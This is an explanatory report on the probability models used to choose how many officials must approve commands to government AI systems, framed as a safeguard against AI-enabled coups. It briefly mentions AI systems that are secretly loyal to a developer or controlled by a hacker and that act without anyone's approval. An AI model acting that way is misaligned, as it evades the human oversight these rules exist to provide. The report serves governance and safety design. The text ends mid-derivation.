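# Choosing how many approvers a command needs: probability models of m-of-n thresholds for government AI

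## What an approval threshold does and the two ways it fails

An m-of-n rule lets a command go ahead only if at least *m* of *n* designated people, called signers, approve it. The number *m* is the threshold. Raising it makes it harder for a corrupt group to push a bad command through, but easier for a few deaths, absences or lost keys to hold up a good one. Whoever designs the rule can use probability models to estimate both risks before choosing *m* and *n*.

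In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) considered a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the signing key, bills are easy to pay, but any one executive can commit fraud. Requiring every executive to take part makes both fraud and routine payments hard. The standard compromise is to require three signatures, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

A more official example comes from the internet's domain name system, which turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. One cryptographic key authenticates the top level of that system, and IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, keeps the key in a secure device. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, activating the device takes three of the seven smart cards issued for it, and "cryptographic officers" from outside IANA's staff control the cards. A talk by Ondřej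 Filip describes two American sites with seven officers each and four signing ceremonies a year.

A rule on paper depends on somebody honest to count the signatures. Locks can do the counting instead, at a price. Shamir cites a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Every possible group of five needs a lock that none of the five can open, which comes to 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. Shamir's own solution is algebra. Two points fix a straight line, three fix a parabola, and in general *m* points fix a curve of degree *m* − 1. So draw a random curve of that degree whose height at zero is the secret key, and give each signer one other point on it. Any *m* signers can pool their points, recover the curve and read off the key. A group with *m* − 1 points learns nothing, because every possible value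 of the key still fits what they have. (Shamir does the sums in modular arithmetic, which makes that last statement exact.)

### Why thresholds have come up for government AI

The reason to want such a rule for AI systems is to guard against coups. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) observes that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, and any of them may refuse. Their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been a check on leaders throughout history. If AI systems that obey one person take over this work, the check disappears, and a leader could stage a coup without persuading anybody.

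The whole army would not have to be automated either, because a small force can carry out a coup when the rest of the army does not intervene. Forethought points out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

Forethought proposes distributing control over military AI so that no individual commands enough of it to seize power. Orders could pass through several officials in the ordinary hierarchy, or they could need approval from several high-ranking officials, perhaps with a judicial veto. Larger changes would need more approvers. For a single national AI project, Forethought suggests that especially high-stakes decisions might need approval from several senior people or even the legislature. It acknowledges significant uncertainty about which rules would work best, and it gives no threshold arithmetic or values for *m*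 and *n*. "Several" could therefore mean three of five or nine of ten, which are very different rules.

Required approvals would restore only some of the old dependence on people's cooperation. A coup that once needed many people to go along would now need *m* signers. Any *n* − *m* + 1 signers can stop it by refusing, so under a four-of-seven rule four refusals are enough. Shamir noted that, in a group of mutually suspicious people, a suitable *m* and *n* let a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block. A judicial veto works differently because one judge's refusal stops the order however many signers approve.

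The rule also governs only the orders that pass through it. Forethought proposes distributed control for one path to a coup, a flawed chain of command. An AI system that is secretly loyal to its developer or controlled by a hacker could act without anyone's approval, and Forethought proposes separate measures for those cases, including audits and several independent suppliers. It also concedes that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards before attempting a coup. The threshold models assume that the rule is in force and that the AI systems follow it.

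### Wrongful approval and blocked commands

An improper command is one that the rule exists to stop, such as an order to use AI forces in a seizure of power. *Wrongful approval* happens when *m* or more signers approve an improper command. The opposite failure is a *blocked command*, a proper command that fewer than *m* signers can approve in time. A(*m*) is the probability that an improper command is wrongfully approved once somebody has submitted it, and B(*m*) is the probability that a proper command is blocked once submitted. Neither includes how often people submit such commands.

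The *corruption probability*, *c*, is the chance that a given signer's approval goes to an improper command, whether because the signer is in on the plot, has taken a bribe, or is acting under threat, or because a thief is using the signer's key. It includes victims of threats and theft, though they aren't corrupt in the usual sense, because their approvals still count toward the threshold.

The *unavailability probability*, *u*, is the chance that a given signer cannot approve a proper command in time, whether because of death, absence, cut communications or a lost key. A signer's *u* depends on the command's *response window*, the period within which approvals must arrive for the command to be useful. For example, a signer on a ten-hour flight is available for a decision due next week but not for one due in an hour.

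A 2025 online election held by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the cryptologists' professional body, is a clear example of a blocked command. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* recounts that one trustee lost his part and the association had to void the election. It then moved to a two-of-three rule. Heise's *WTF* reports that a month of voting for seven posts had gone to waste, and that collusion had seemed a greater risk than a lockout. The association may have been right that collusion would be worse, but its original rule left no margin for losing even one part of the key.

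IANA tries to have at least four officers at each ceremony, though three would do, in case one cannot perform. In March 2020 the pandemic threatened to keep all of them away. Reid (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, passed on a plan from IANA's Kim Davies for about six staff to run the ceremony with three officers' credentials. The officers would send in their access keys beforehand, or staff would drill open the deposit boxes. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020), staff at the April ceremony would act for four representatives, who had sent in their keys and would follow online.

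The three-of-seven rule formally survived, but a few colleagues in one room held what three outsiders normally bring, with the drill available as a fallback. Auditors and remote witnesses made up for some of the loss. Still, an emergency route around a blocked command can also lead to a wrongful approval, and a model that uses only the official *m* will miss that risk.

A command can be blocked for reasons unrelated to the signers. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) reports that the February ceremony was postponed because an equipment fault cut off access to a safe. That could have happened even with every officer present and willing, so a model built from *u* alone leaves out this kind of failure.

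A signer who refuses on principle withholds one approval, so the tally looks the same as if that signer were dead or out of reach. The refusal serves the rule's purpose if the command is improper, but it helps to block a proper command if the signer has misjudged it. The definition of *u* leaves such refusals out, so a designer who expects honest disagreement over proper commands must either raise *u* or model the disagreement separately. If the system records only approvals, a leader whose order falls one approval short could also claim that the missing signer was merely unreachable and ask for a substitute. Recording refusals as well would provide evidence against that claim.

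### Counting before any probabilities

Designers can choose *m* and *n* without any probabilities, by deciding how many failures of each kind the rule has to withstand. Suppose it must withstand *f* corrupt signers and *d* unavailable ones. The corrupt signers must fall short of the threshold by themselves, so *m* must exceed *f*. With *d* signers missing, the others must still be able to reach the threshold, so *n* − *m* must be at least *d*. The smallest threshold that meets the first condition is *f* + 1. Putting that into the second gives

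*n* ≥ *f* + *d* + 1.

Withstanding three corrupt signers and three unavailable ones therefore takes at least seven people, and with exactly seven, the threshold must be four. NIST (2019), the American standards agency, similarly describes the security of threshold cryptography as goals that hold even if an attacker has compromised *f* of the *n* components. Shamir's suggestion for a robust scheme, *n* = 2*m* − 1, is the case where *f* and *d* are equal.

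| Rule | Corrupt signers it withstands (*m* − 1) | Unavailable signers it withstands (*n* − *m*) |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' cabinet, 6 of 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Internet root key, 3 of 7 | 2 | 4 |
| IACR election in 2025, 3 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| IACR after the lost key, 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two tolerances always add up to *n* − 1, so with a fixed number of signers, tolerating one more corrupt signer means tolerating one fewer absent signer. The rule also depends on bribed signers continuing to approve proper commands, which they might not do.

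The larger gap is that counting doesn't measure how likely it is that more than *f* signers are corrupt or more than *d* are unavailable. By this measure a three-of-three rule and a three-of-300 rule are equally good against corruption, since each withstands two corrupt signers. But if one person in fifty would go along with a plot, a body of 300 contains six such people on average, and the plotters need only three. Adding signers without raising the threshold gives plotters more people to bribe, and the inequality has no term for that or for the harm each kind of failure does. A rule that withstands three failures of each kind may be badly balanced if absences are common and plots are rare, or if one successful plot would do more damage than a thousand delays.

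### Independence, and an example with seven signers

Probabilities fill the first of these gaps. A probability runs from 0, for something that never happens, to 1, for something that always does. A probability of 0.02 means two times in a hundred over the long run. Two events are *independent* if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. If each of two signers is unavailable one time in ten, and their absences are independent, both are unavailable one time in a hundred (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). If they are always absent together, for example because they travel on the same plane, both are unavailable one time in ten. The absences of the root-key officers in 2020 were much closer to this second case.

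This example assumes, for now, that seven signers fail independently. Each has a probability *c* = 0.02 of approving an improper command and a probability *u* = 0.10 of being unable to approve a proper one in time. These numbers are invented, and finding real ones is a hard problem. On average, 0.14 of the seven signers would approve a given improper command, and 0.7 would be unavailable to approve a given proper one.

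The two extreme thresholds can be calculated by multiplication alone. If all seven signers must approve, an improper command succeeds with probability 0.02⁷, about one in 781 billion. But a proper command needs all seven to be available, which has probability 0.90⁷, or 0.478, so the rule would block 52% of proper commands. If one approval is enough, the rule blocks a proper command only when all seven signers are unavailable, which has a probability of one in ten million. But an improper command then fails only if all seven signers are sound, which has probability 0.98⁷, or 0.868, so about 13% of improper commands would go through. Few governments could accept either rule. Calculating the results for thresholds from two to six requires adding up the combinations of signers who might fail, which the binomial formula does.

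## The calculation when signers fail independently

Suppose the rule requires three approvals from the same seven signers, each with a 2% chance of being corrupt. The chance that three particular signers are corrupt and the other four are sound is 0.02³ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.0000074. Any three corrupt signers would be enough, and there are 35 different groups of three among seven people. (There are 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 ways to pick three people in order, and each group appears in six orders.) Each group is equally likely to be the corrupt one, and the 35 cases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add. The chance that exactly three signers are corrupt is therefore 35 × 0.0000074, or about 0.00026.

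The same steps work for any numbers. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of different groups of *k* people among *n*. The probability that exactly *k* of *n* signers are corrupt is then

C(*n*, *k*) × *c*ᵏ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Statisticians call this the binomial distribution. An improper command also goes through if more than *m* signers are corrupt, so the probability of wrongful approval adds up all the terms from *m* upwards:

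A(*m*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *c*ᵏ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* = *m*, *m* + 1, …, *n*.

Under a three-of-seven rule the first term supplies nearly the whole total. Four corrupt signers are only about a fiftieth as likely as three.

For blocked commands, count absences. The rule can spare *n* − *m* signers, so the sum starts one above that:

B(*m*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *u*ᵏ × (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* = *n* − *m* + 1, …, *n*.

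Independence comes in where the formula multiplies the signers' probabilities together. The assumption that all signers are alike comes in where it gives every group of *k* the same probability. With *c* = 0.02 and *u* = 0.10, the seven possible thresholds give these results:

| Rule | A(*m*), wrongful approval | About one in | B(*m*), blocked command | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.0000001 | 10 million |
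| 2 of 7 | 0.0079 | 130 | 0.0000064 | 160,000 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.00026 | 3,800 | 0.00018 | 5,700 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0000053 | 190,000 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.000000065 | 15 million | 0.026 | 39 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.00000000044 | 2.3 billion | 0.15 | 7 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.0000000000013 | 780 billion | 0.52 | 2 |

Going from three approvals to four makes wrongful approval about 50 times rarer and blocked commands about 15 times more common. Going from four to five makes wrongful approval another 80 times rarer and blocked commands another nine times more common. A government that issued a hundred proper commands a year would have one blocked every three or four years under four-of-seven, and two or three blocked a year under five-of-seven. The two failure probabilities are closest at three-of-seven, but this is a reason to choose it only if the two failures are equally harmful, and their relative harm has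 to be estimated separately.

### Meeting two targets at once

A designer who can also choose *n* can start from acceptable failure rates. Suppose at most one improper command in a million may go through and at most one proper command in a thousand may be blocked. With seven signers, no threshold meets both targets. Requiring four approvals lets through too many improper commands, and requiring five blocks too many proper ones.

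Raising *m* always lowers A and raises B, so the search for a larger group is short. For each *n*, the designer finds the smallest threshold that meets the first target, then checks whether it also meets the second. If it doesn't, no threshold for that *n* meets both, and the designer moves on to the next *n*. The search starts at four signers because with three or fewer, even a unanimous rule misses the first target (0.02³ is eight in a million).

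| Signers | Smallest *m* with A ≤ 0.000001 | B at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.081 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.026 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.0050 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.00089 |

Five-of-nine is the smallest rule that meets both. Adding a sixth signer makes matters worse because it gives plotters one more candidate and raises the threshold to five. The seventh, eighth and ninth signers can then join without raising it again.

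Factory inspectors have long solved the same problem. They test a sample from a batch and reject the batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defective items. They reject good batches if the limit is too strict and accept bad ones if it is too lax. NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* recommends either using published tables or fixing two points, one for each kind of error, and solving for the sample size and the limit together. Inspectors have an advantage over designers of approval rules because defective items turn up often enough to count.

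### Why larger groups help, and when they don't

If a designer adds signers but keeps the threshold at a fixed fraction of the group, *t* = *m*/*n*, both failure probabilities eventually shrink exponentially, provided that *t* lies between *c* and 1 − *u* (here, 2% and 90%). In a large group, the corrupt share tends to be near 2% and the available share near 90%, so a threshold between the two is too high for the corrupt signers to meet but low enough for the available ones.

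Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give an inequality that makes this precise. Applied to wrongful approval, it is

A(*m*) ≤ [ (*c*/*t*)ᵗ × ((1 − *c*)/(1 − *t*))¹⁻ᵗ ]ⁿ, when *t* is greater than *c*.

The quantity in square brackets is a weighted geometric average of two numbers, *c*/*t* and (1 − *c*)/(1 − *t*), with weights *t* and 1 − *t*. Their ordinary average with the same weights is *c* + (1 − *c*) = 1. A geometric average is below the ordinary one unless the numbers are equal, which here would require *t* = *c*. So the bracket is less than 1, and its *n*th power approaches zero as *n* grows. For blocked commands, *u* replaces *c* and 1 − *t* replaces *t*, so the condition becomes 1 − *t* > *u*, or *t* < 1 − *u*.

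At a threshold of half the signers, the brackets are 0.28 for wrongful approval and 0.60 for blocked commands, so each added signer cuts the ceiling on A by 72% and the ceiling on B by 40%. The true values are below those ceilings. With a four-of-eight rule, A is about one in 95,000 and B is about one in 2,300. With ten-of-twenty, A is one in 635 billion and B is one in 1.4 million.

Outside the range, adding signers makes the rule work worse. If 10% of signers are usually missing, a rule that requires approval from 95% of all signers blocks 61% of proper commands with twenty signers and 94% with a hundred.

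Even inside the range, rules that require the same fraction of signers can differ greatly in safety. Two-of-three and four-of-six both require two thirds, but two-of-three has an A of about 0.0012, or one in 840, and four-of-six has an A of about 0.0000023, or one in 430,000. Defeating two-of-three takes two corrupt signers, who can be any of three pairs, so the probability is roughly 3*c*². Defeating four-of-six takes four, in any of 15 combinations, so the probability is roughly 15*c*⁴. Each of the two additional corrupt signers multiplies the probability by 0.02, while the extra combinations multiply it by only five. Four-of-six also blocks fewer proper commands, 1.6% against 2.8%. A law that requires "a two-thirds majority of the designated officials" therefore leaves most of the protection undecided until someone sets the number of officials.

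Knowing *m* without *n* is not enough either. The value of A is one in 125,000 for three-of-three and 94% for three-of-300, although the simple count is the same for both.

### Signers with different probabilities

Real signers differ in *u* and *c*. A minister who travels constantly has a higher *u* than a judge who works in one building, and a signer with heavy debts may have a higher *c* than the others. If signer *i* has corruption probability *c*ᵢ, the groups of *k* no longer share one probability. For each possible group, we have to multiply the *c*ᵢ of its members by the 1 − *c*ᵢ of everyone else, then add up the results. This gives the Poisson-binomial distribution, which becomes the ordinary binomial when all the *c*ᵢ are equal.

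Listing the groups becomes hopeless quickly, since thirty signers have more than a billion possible subsets. A short recursion avoids the list by bringing in one signer at a time. Keep a row of numbers *P*(0), *P*(1), *P*(2) and so on, where *P*(*k*) is the chance that exactly *k* of the signers so far are corrupt. Before anyone has joined, *P*(0) = 1 and the rest are zero. When signer *i* joins, replace every entry using the old row:

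new *P*(*k*) = old *P*(*k*) × (1 − *c*ᵢ) + old *P*(*k* − 1) × *c*ᵢ.

There are two ways to have *k* corrupt signers after the newcomer arrives. Either there were *k* already and the newcomer is sound, or there were *k* − 1 and the newcomer is corrupt. Here is the recursion for three signers with corruption probabilities of 1%, 2% and 10%:

| Signers so far | *P*(0) | *P*(1) | *P*(2) | *P*(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
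| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First (0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Second (0.02) | 0.9702 | 0.0296 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Third (0.10) | 0.87318 | 0.12366 | 0.00314 | 0.00002 |

Under a two-of-three rule, A is 0.00316, the sum of the last two entries in the bottom row. The same calculation with each signer's *u* in place of *c* gives B. A spreadsheet can handle thirty signers in about 500 such steps.

If the designer ignores the differences between signers and uses their average probability, 4.3% in this example, the ordinary binomial gives 0.0055, which is too high. Tang and Tang cite a theorem of Hoeffding's that explains why. Among groups with the same average, the number of corrupt signers varies most when everyone has the same probability. So the ordinary binomial never understates A as long as the threshold is at least one above the expected number of corrupt signers, and it never understates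 B as long as the rule tolerates at least the expected number of absentees. Both conditions hold for every threshold from two to six in the seven-signer example.

The effect can be large. Suppose six of the seven signers have a *c* of 1% and the seventh has 8%, so the average is still 2%. Four-of-seven then gives an A of 1.7 in a million, about a third of the figure for seven identical signers. This is reassuring only if the differences between signers are known and the estimate of their average is right.

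### The same arithmetic for groups of computers

Computer scientists face a similar problem. Large online services keep copies of their data on several machines, which use a "consensus protocol" to agree on each change even when some of them have failed. Designers usually promise only that the system works with up to *f* failures. The inequality *n* ≥ *f* + *d* + 1 uses the same kind of counting. In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue that such counting hides what matters. They instead calculate the probability of each combination of failed machines and add up the probabilities of those in which the system still works.

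Their first example is Raft, a popular protocol for machines that may crash but don't otherwise misbehave. It needs a majority of machines to be working. With three machines, each with a 1% chance of failure, it works 99.97% of the time. Nine machines, each with an 8% chance of failure, are just as reliable. In this report's terms, 99.97% is the value of 1 − B for both a two-of-three rule with *u* = 0.01 and a five-of-nine rule with *u* = 0.08. If the less reliable machines cost a tenth as much each, the larger group costs about a third as much as the smaller one. The equivalent for signers would be a larger panel of busier people, each more likely to be unavailable.

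The second example is closer to the approval problem because it has two competing failures. PBFT is a protocol for machines that an attacker may control. It can fail on safety, meaning that machines end up with conflicting records, or on liveness, meaning that they stop making progress. Four machines and five machines both tolerate one fault, so by the usual count the fifth adds nothing. Frank and colleagues found that at a 1% failure rate the fifth machine makes PBFT 42 to 60 times safer but reduces liveness by a factor of 1.67. PBFT becomes safer because four of five machines must agree instead of three of four. In the running example, the same change from three-of-four signers to four-of-five makes wrongful approval 40 times rarer and blocked commands 1.6 times more common.

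They also considered groups of machines with different failure rates. Replacing three of seven machines that had an 8% chance of failure with machines that had a 1% chance raised Raft's safety only from 99.88% to 99.98%, because the protocol ignores which machines are more reliable. Requiring at least one reliable machine in every quorum, the set of machines whose agreement counts, would raise the durability of the data to 99.994%. An approval rule could similarly require one of the *m* approvals to come from a short list of highly trusted signers, but it would then block every command for which nobody on the list was available.

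The addition carries over to people, since it works for anything that either fails or doesn't. Frank and colleagues suggest using failure probabilities to express trust in people, with a lower value for a partner under a long-standing contract and a higher one for members of an enemy state.

Their other assumptions fit people less well. They hold each machine's failure probability constant, though they note that disks fail more often when new and when worn out. A signer's *c* can also change, for example after a new appointment or a threat to the signer's family. They assume independence to keep the calculation simple, but they stress that real faults cluster around events such as software updates, and they call modelling correlated failures an open challenge. Independence is harder to justify for officials, who share employers, buildings and political loyalties.

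The biggest difference is in the data. Data centre operators record faults across huge fleets of similar machines, so Frank and colleagues can cite an annual failure rate of 4% for ordinary server faults and about 0.01% at Google for processors that silently compute wrong answers. There is no comparably large group of similar generals from which to estimate a failure rate.

### Why a one-in-a-million result should arouse suspicion

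The lower rows of the seven-signer table contain probabilities that no one could check by experience. They are also very sensitive to the inputs. If *c* is really 4% but the designer assumed 2%, wrongful approval under four-of-seven is 15 times more likely than calculated.

A deeper problem is that the calculation may be wrong in kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a disaster has two parts:

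P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it does. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the report is flawed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if all journals received the scrutiny that top journals do.

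This applies to five-of-seven, with its calculated A of 0.000000065. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the signers are not independent, perhaps because one person appointed them all, and that an improper command would then have a 1% chance of passing. These two figures are invented, like the others, but they add 0.0001 to A, which makes it about 1,500 times larger. The same doubt barely changes the 2.6% chance of a blocked command. Small probabilities are more sensitive to such doubts than moderate ones, and the smallest in these tables are for the failure that the rule exists to prevent.

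Nuclear engineers deal with this by rejecting claims of very low failure probabilities. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, limits the reliability an operator can claim for any single system, however many back-ups it contains. The limit is typically between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 100,000. Claims of higher reliability should be exceptional and need very strong justification. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explain that one design error, maintenance mistake or flood can defeat all the back-ups together, so adding more can improve reliability only up to a point.

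No one has worked out the right cut-off for a panel of officials. Under the most generous nuclear cut-off, the four-, five-, six- and seven-of-seven rules would all be credited with the same chance of wrongful approval, one in 100,000, while their chances of blocking a proper command would still range from 0.3% to 52%. Under the strictest nuclear cut-off, even three-of-seven would be credited with a chance of wrongful approval no lower than one in 1,000.

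## Finding the threshold with the lowest expected loss

Choosing among the seven rules means putting wrongful approvals and blocked commands on one scale. Over a year, the expected loss from wrongful approvals is the number of improper commands that people submit, times A(*m*), times the harm done by each one that gets through. The expected loss from blocked commands is the number of proper commands, times B(*m*), times the harm of blocking one. The best threshold has the smallest total. Dividing that total by the yearly harm of blocking every proper command doesn't change which threshold wins, and it leaves

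R × A(*m*) + B(*m*),

where R, the *cost ratio*, is

R = (improper commands per year × harm of each if approved) / (proper commands per year × harm of each if blocked).

Suppose a typical proper command sends AI-controlled aircraft to a flooded region, and blocking one costs $1 million on average. With 100 such commands a year, blocking them all would cost $100 million a year. An improper command might order AI forces to close the legislature and arrest its members. If somebody tries this once in fifty years and success would do $5 trillion of damage, letting every attempt succeed would cost an average of $100 billion a year, so R is 1,000. These dollar figures, like the probabilities, are invented.

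A designer can easily forget the frequencies and compare only the two harms. This would give a ratio of five million, which is 5,000 times too high, and lead the designer to choose six-of-seven instead of four-of-seven. The higher threshold would block about 15 proper commands every year instead of one every three or four years.

The harm of a blocked command is also an average, and rare emergencies can dominate it. If one proper command in 10,000 is an order to repel an invasion, and blocking it costs $100 billion, the average harm rises from $1 million to about $11 million and R drops to about 91. A designer could give emergencies their own rule with a lower threshold, but plotters would then call their coup an emergency to get the lower threshold.

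The table gives R × A + B for the running example (seven signers, *c* = 0.02, *u* = 0.10). A value of 1 equals the loss from blocking every proper command.

| R | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.00044** | 0.0027 | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | **0.0081** | 0.026 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 264 | 5.3 | **0.091** | 0.15 |

### Switches that fail in two ways

Engineers studied this problem in relay circuits before anyone applied it to keys or officials. A relay, an electrically operated switch, can fail to close when it should or fail to open when it should. A circuit can combine *n* relays so that it closes only if at least *k* of them do. A relay that fails to close is like an unavailable signer, and one that fails to open is like a corrupt signer. Ben-Dov (1980) studied the best *k* when the two failures are equally costly and the two situations equally common.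 Phillips (1980), in *k-out-of-n:G Systems Are Preferable*, proved that a *k*-of-*n* rule is the best way to combine identical, independent parts, among all arrangements in which improving a part never makes the whole worse.

In 1988 Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz allowed the costs and frequencies to differ, and extended the analysis from circuits to committees. In their model, a committee considers good and bad projects, its members sometimes misjudge both kinds, and a project goes ahead if *k* members accept it. A hierarchy, their term for a committee in which every member must accept, approves few bad projects but rejects many good ones. A polyarchy, in which one acceptance is enough, rejects few good projects but approves many bad ones.

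Sah and Stiglitz looked for the *k* at which a slight change would no longer raise expected profit. They treated *k* as continuous and approximated the binomial distribution with a normal one. This let them work out whether the best *k* rises or falls when the costs or error rates change, but it did not give them a formula for the best *k*. In *An Explicit Closed-Form Formula for Profit-Maximizing k-out-of-n Systems*, Sah (1990) gave a formula that needs neither approximation.

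### Deriving the formula

Compare a threshold of *m* with a threshold of *m* + 1. The two rules treat a command differently only when exactly *m* signers would approve it. Raising the threshold therefore stops the improper commands that have exactly *m* corrupt signers behind them, and it blocks the proper commands for which exactly *m* signers are available. It is worth doing if

R × C(*n*, *m*) × *c*ᵐ × (1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻ᵐ > C(*n*, *m*) × (1 − *u*)ᵐ × *u*ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

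The number of possible groups, C(*n*, *m*), is the same on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives

R > ((1 − *u*)/*c*)ᵐ × (*u*/(1 − *c*))ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

Each time *m* goes up by one, the right-hand side grows by a factor of (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)/(*uc*), which is 441 in the running example. So the designer keeps raising the threshold until the inequality fails, and the first *m* at which it fails is the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for *m* gives Sah's formula:

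*m*\* = [ln R + *n* ln((1 − *c*)/*u*)] / ln[(1 − *u*)(1 − *c*)/(*uc*)], rounded up.

For the running example, *n* ln((1 − *c*)/*u*) is 7 × ln 9.8, or 15.98, and the denominator is ln 441, or 6.09. With R = 1, the formula gives 15.98/6.09 = 2.62, which rounds up to a threshold of three. It gives 3.76 with R = 1,000 and 4.89 with R = 1,000,000, which round up to four and five. If the formula gives a whole number, that threshold and the next one up are equally good. If it gives a number above *n*, every signer should have to approve.

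The inequality also shows how far R can move before the answer changes:

| Best rule | Range of R |
|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0.00005 to 0.022 |
| 3 of 7 | 0.022 to 9.9 |
| 4 of 7 | 9.9 to 4,400 |
| 5 of 7 | 4,400 to 1.9 million |
| 6 of 7 | 1.9 million to 850 million |
| 7 of 7 | above 850 million |

This makes even a rough estimate of R useful. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, recommend starting from a plausible range for R and finding which thresholds are best somewhere within it. If a government thinks R is between 100 and 4,000, four-of-seven is best throughout that range. If it can only narrow R to between 1,000 and a million, the choice is between four and five. A mistake near a boundary adds little to the expected loss, because the two neighbouring rules have equal expected losses at the boundary. Li and Hai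 also prove that the best threshold never falls as R rises, even when the signers' votes are correlated, although correlation can change which threshold is best at a given R.

An experiment tested the method on panels of AI models that approved or rejected items such as computer programs and factual claims, using 174,384 votes from 28 language models. Half the items were used to estimate the models' error rates, and the other half to measure the losses. Choosing the threshold from the error rates and R, on the assumption of independent errors, cut the average loss by 13% compared with simple majority voting. Allowing for correlation cut it by about another 3%, so most of the gain came from taking R into account. But R stayed between 0.25 and 4 in these tests, and the right answers were known, which is a much easier setting than a coup.

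### How the best threshold moves

When R = 1, the formula before rounding puts the best fraction of signers between *c* and 1 − *u*, the same range in which larger groups reduce both failures. If *u* and *c* are also equal, the best threshold is half the signers or close to it. It moves above half if wrongful approvals are more harmful or *c* is higher than *u*, and the opposite changes move it below. For government AI, absences are probably more common than corruption, which lowers the best threshold, but a coup would be far worse than a delay, which raises it. No general theorem determines whether the best threshold is above or below half in that case. In the running example, the best rule requires more than half the signers only when R exceeds 9.9.

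Each added signer raises the unrounded threshold by between *c* and 1 − *u*, and by less than half a signature if *u* is larger than *c*. In the example, the increase is 0.37, so the threshold should rise by about three for every eight people who join the panel.

Raising the loss ratio R, by contrast, adds the same number of signatures to the best threshold whatever the size of the group. Going from R = 1 to R = 1,000,000 adds ln(1,000,000)/ln 441, or about 2.3. With seven signers, the best thresholds at R = 1, 1,000 and 1,000,000 are three, four and five. With seventy signers, they are 27, 28 and 29. A high R therefore justifies a large supermajority on a small panel but hardly changes the best fraction on a large one, because a few extra signatures make wrongful approval far less likely.

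Sah also proved that a higher *c* raises the best threshold when R is at least 1, and that a higher *u* lowers it when R is at most 1. The second effect often holds at larger R too. It holds as long as the unrounded threshold is below the expected number of available signers (6.3 in the example).

This all assumes that 1 − *u* is greater than *c*, meaning that a signer is more likely to be able to approve a proper command than to approve an improper one. That may not hold when signers have very little time to respond. Suppose a command must go out within a minute at night, and each signer has only a 1% chance of answering in time. Plotters can choose when to act and have accomplices waiting, so *c* might still be 2%. Each approval is then evidence that the command is *improper*. The right-hand side of the inequality then shrinks as *m* rises, so if one increase in the threshold is worthwhile,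 every further increase is too. Sah showed that the best threshold in this case requires either no approvals or everyone's. When R is high, it is best to require everyone's, which in practice amounts to banning commands that urgent.

### The formula cannot choose the number of signers

Sah's formula takes *n* as given. *Optimal designs of (k,n-k+1)-out-of-n:F systems (subject to 2 failure modes)* (1991) shows that when *n* and the threshold are chosen together, no pair maximises expected profit, because a larger group with a suitable threshold can always do better. There is therefore no best pair unless the model includes a cost for each signer.

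Suppose, then, that each signer costs $100,000 a year in salary, security and secure communications. With the earlier prices and R = 1,000, the yearly totals are:

| Best rule for each *n* | Expected loss | Cost of signers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | $806,000 | $700,000 | $1,506,000 |
| 5 of 8 | $519,000 | $800,000 | $1,319,000 |
| 5 of 9 | $127,000 | $900,000 | $1,027,000 |
| 5 of 10 | $89,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,089,000 |
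| 6 of 11 | $32,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,132,000 |

Nine signers are cheapest. The calculation flatters large panels, though, because it assumes that every new signer fails independently of the others.

### Bitcoin keys, and thresholds that change with time

People who hold bitcoin can lock it so that spending it takes *m* of *n* digital keys, which sets the risk of theft against the risk of a lockout. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that minimises the owner's expected loss. Let V be the value of the bitcoin, *p* the probability that the owner can reach the threshold and *q* the probability that an attacker can. If the owner can't reach it, the whole of V is gone whatever the attacker does. If both can, they assume an even chance that the attacker gets the money first. The expected loss is therefore

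V(1 − *p*) + ½V*pq*.

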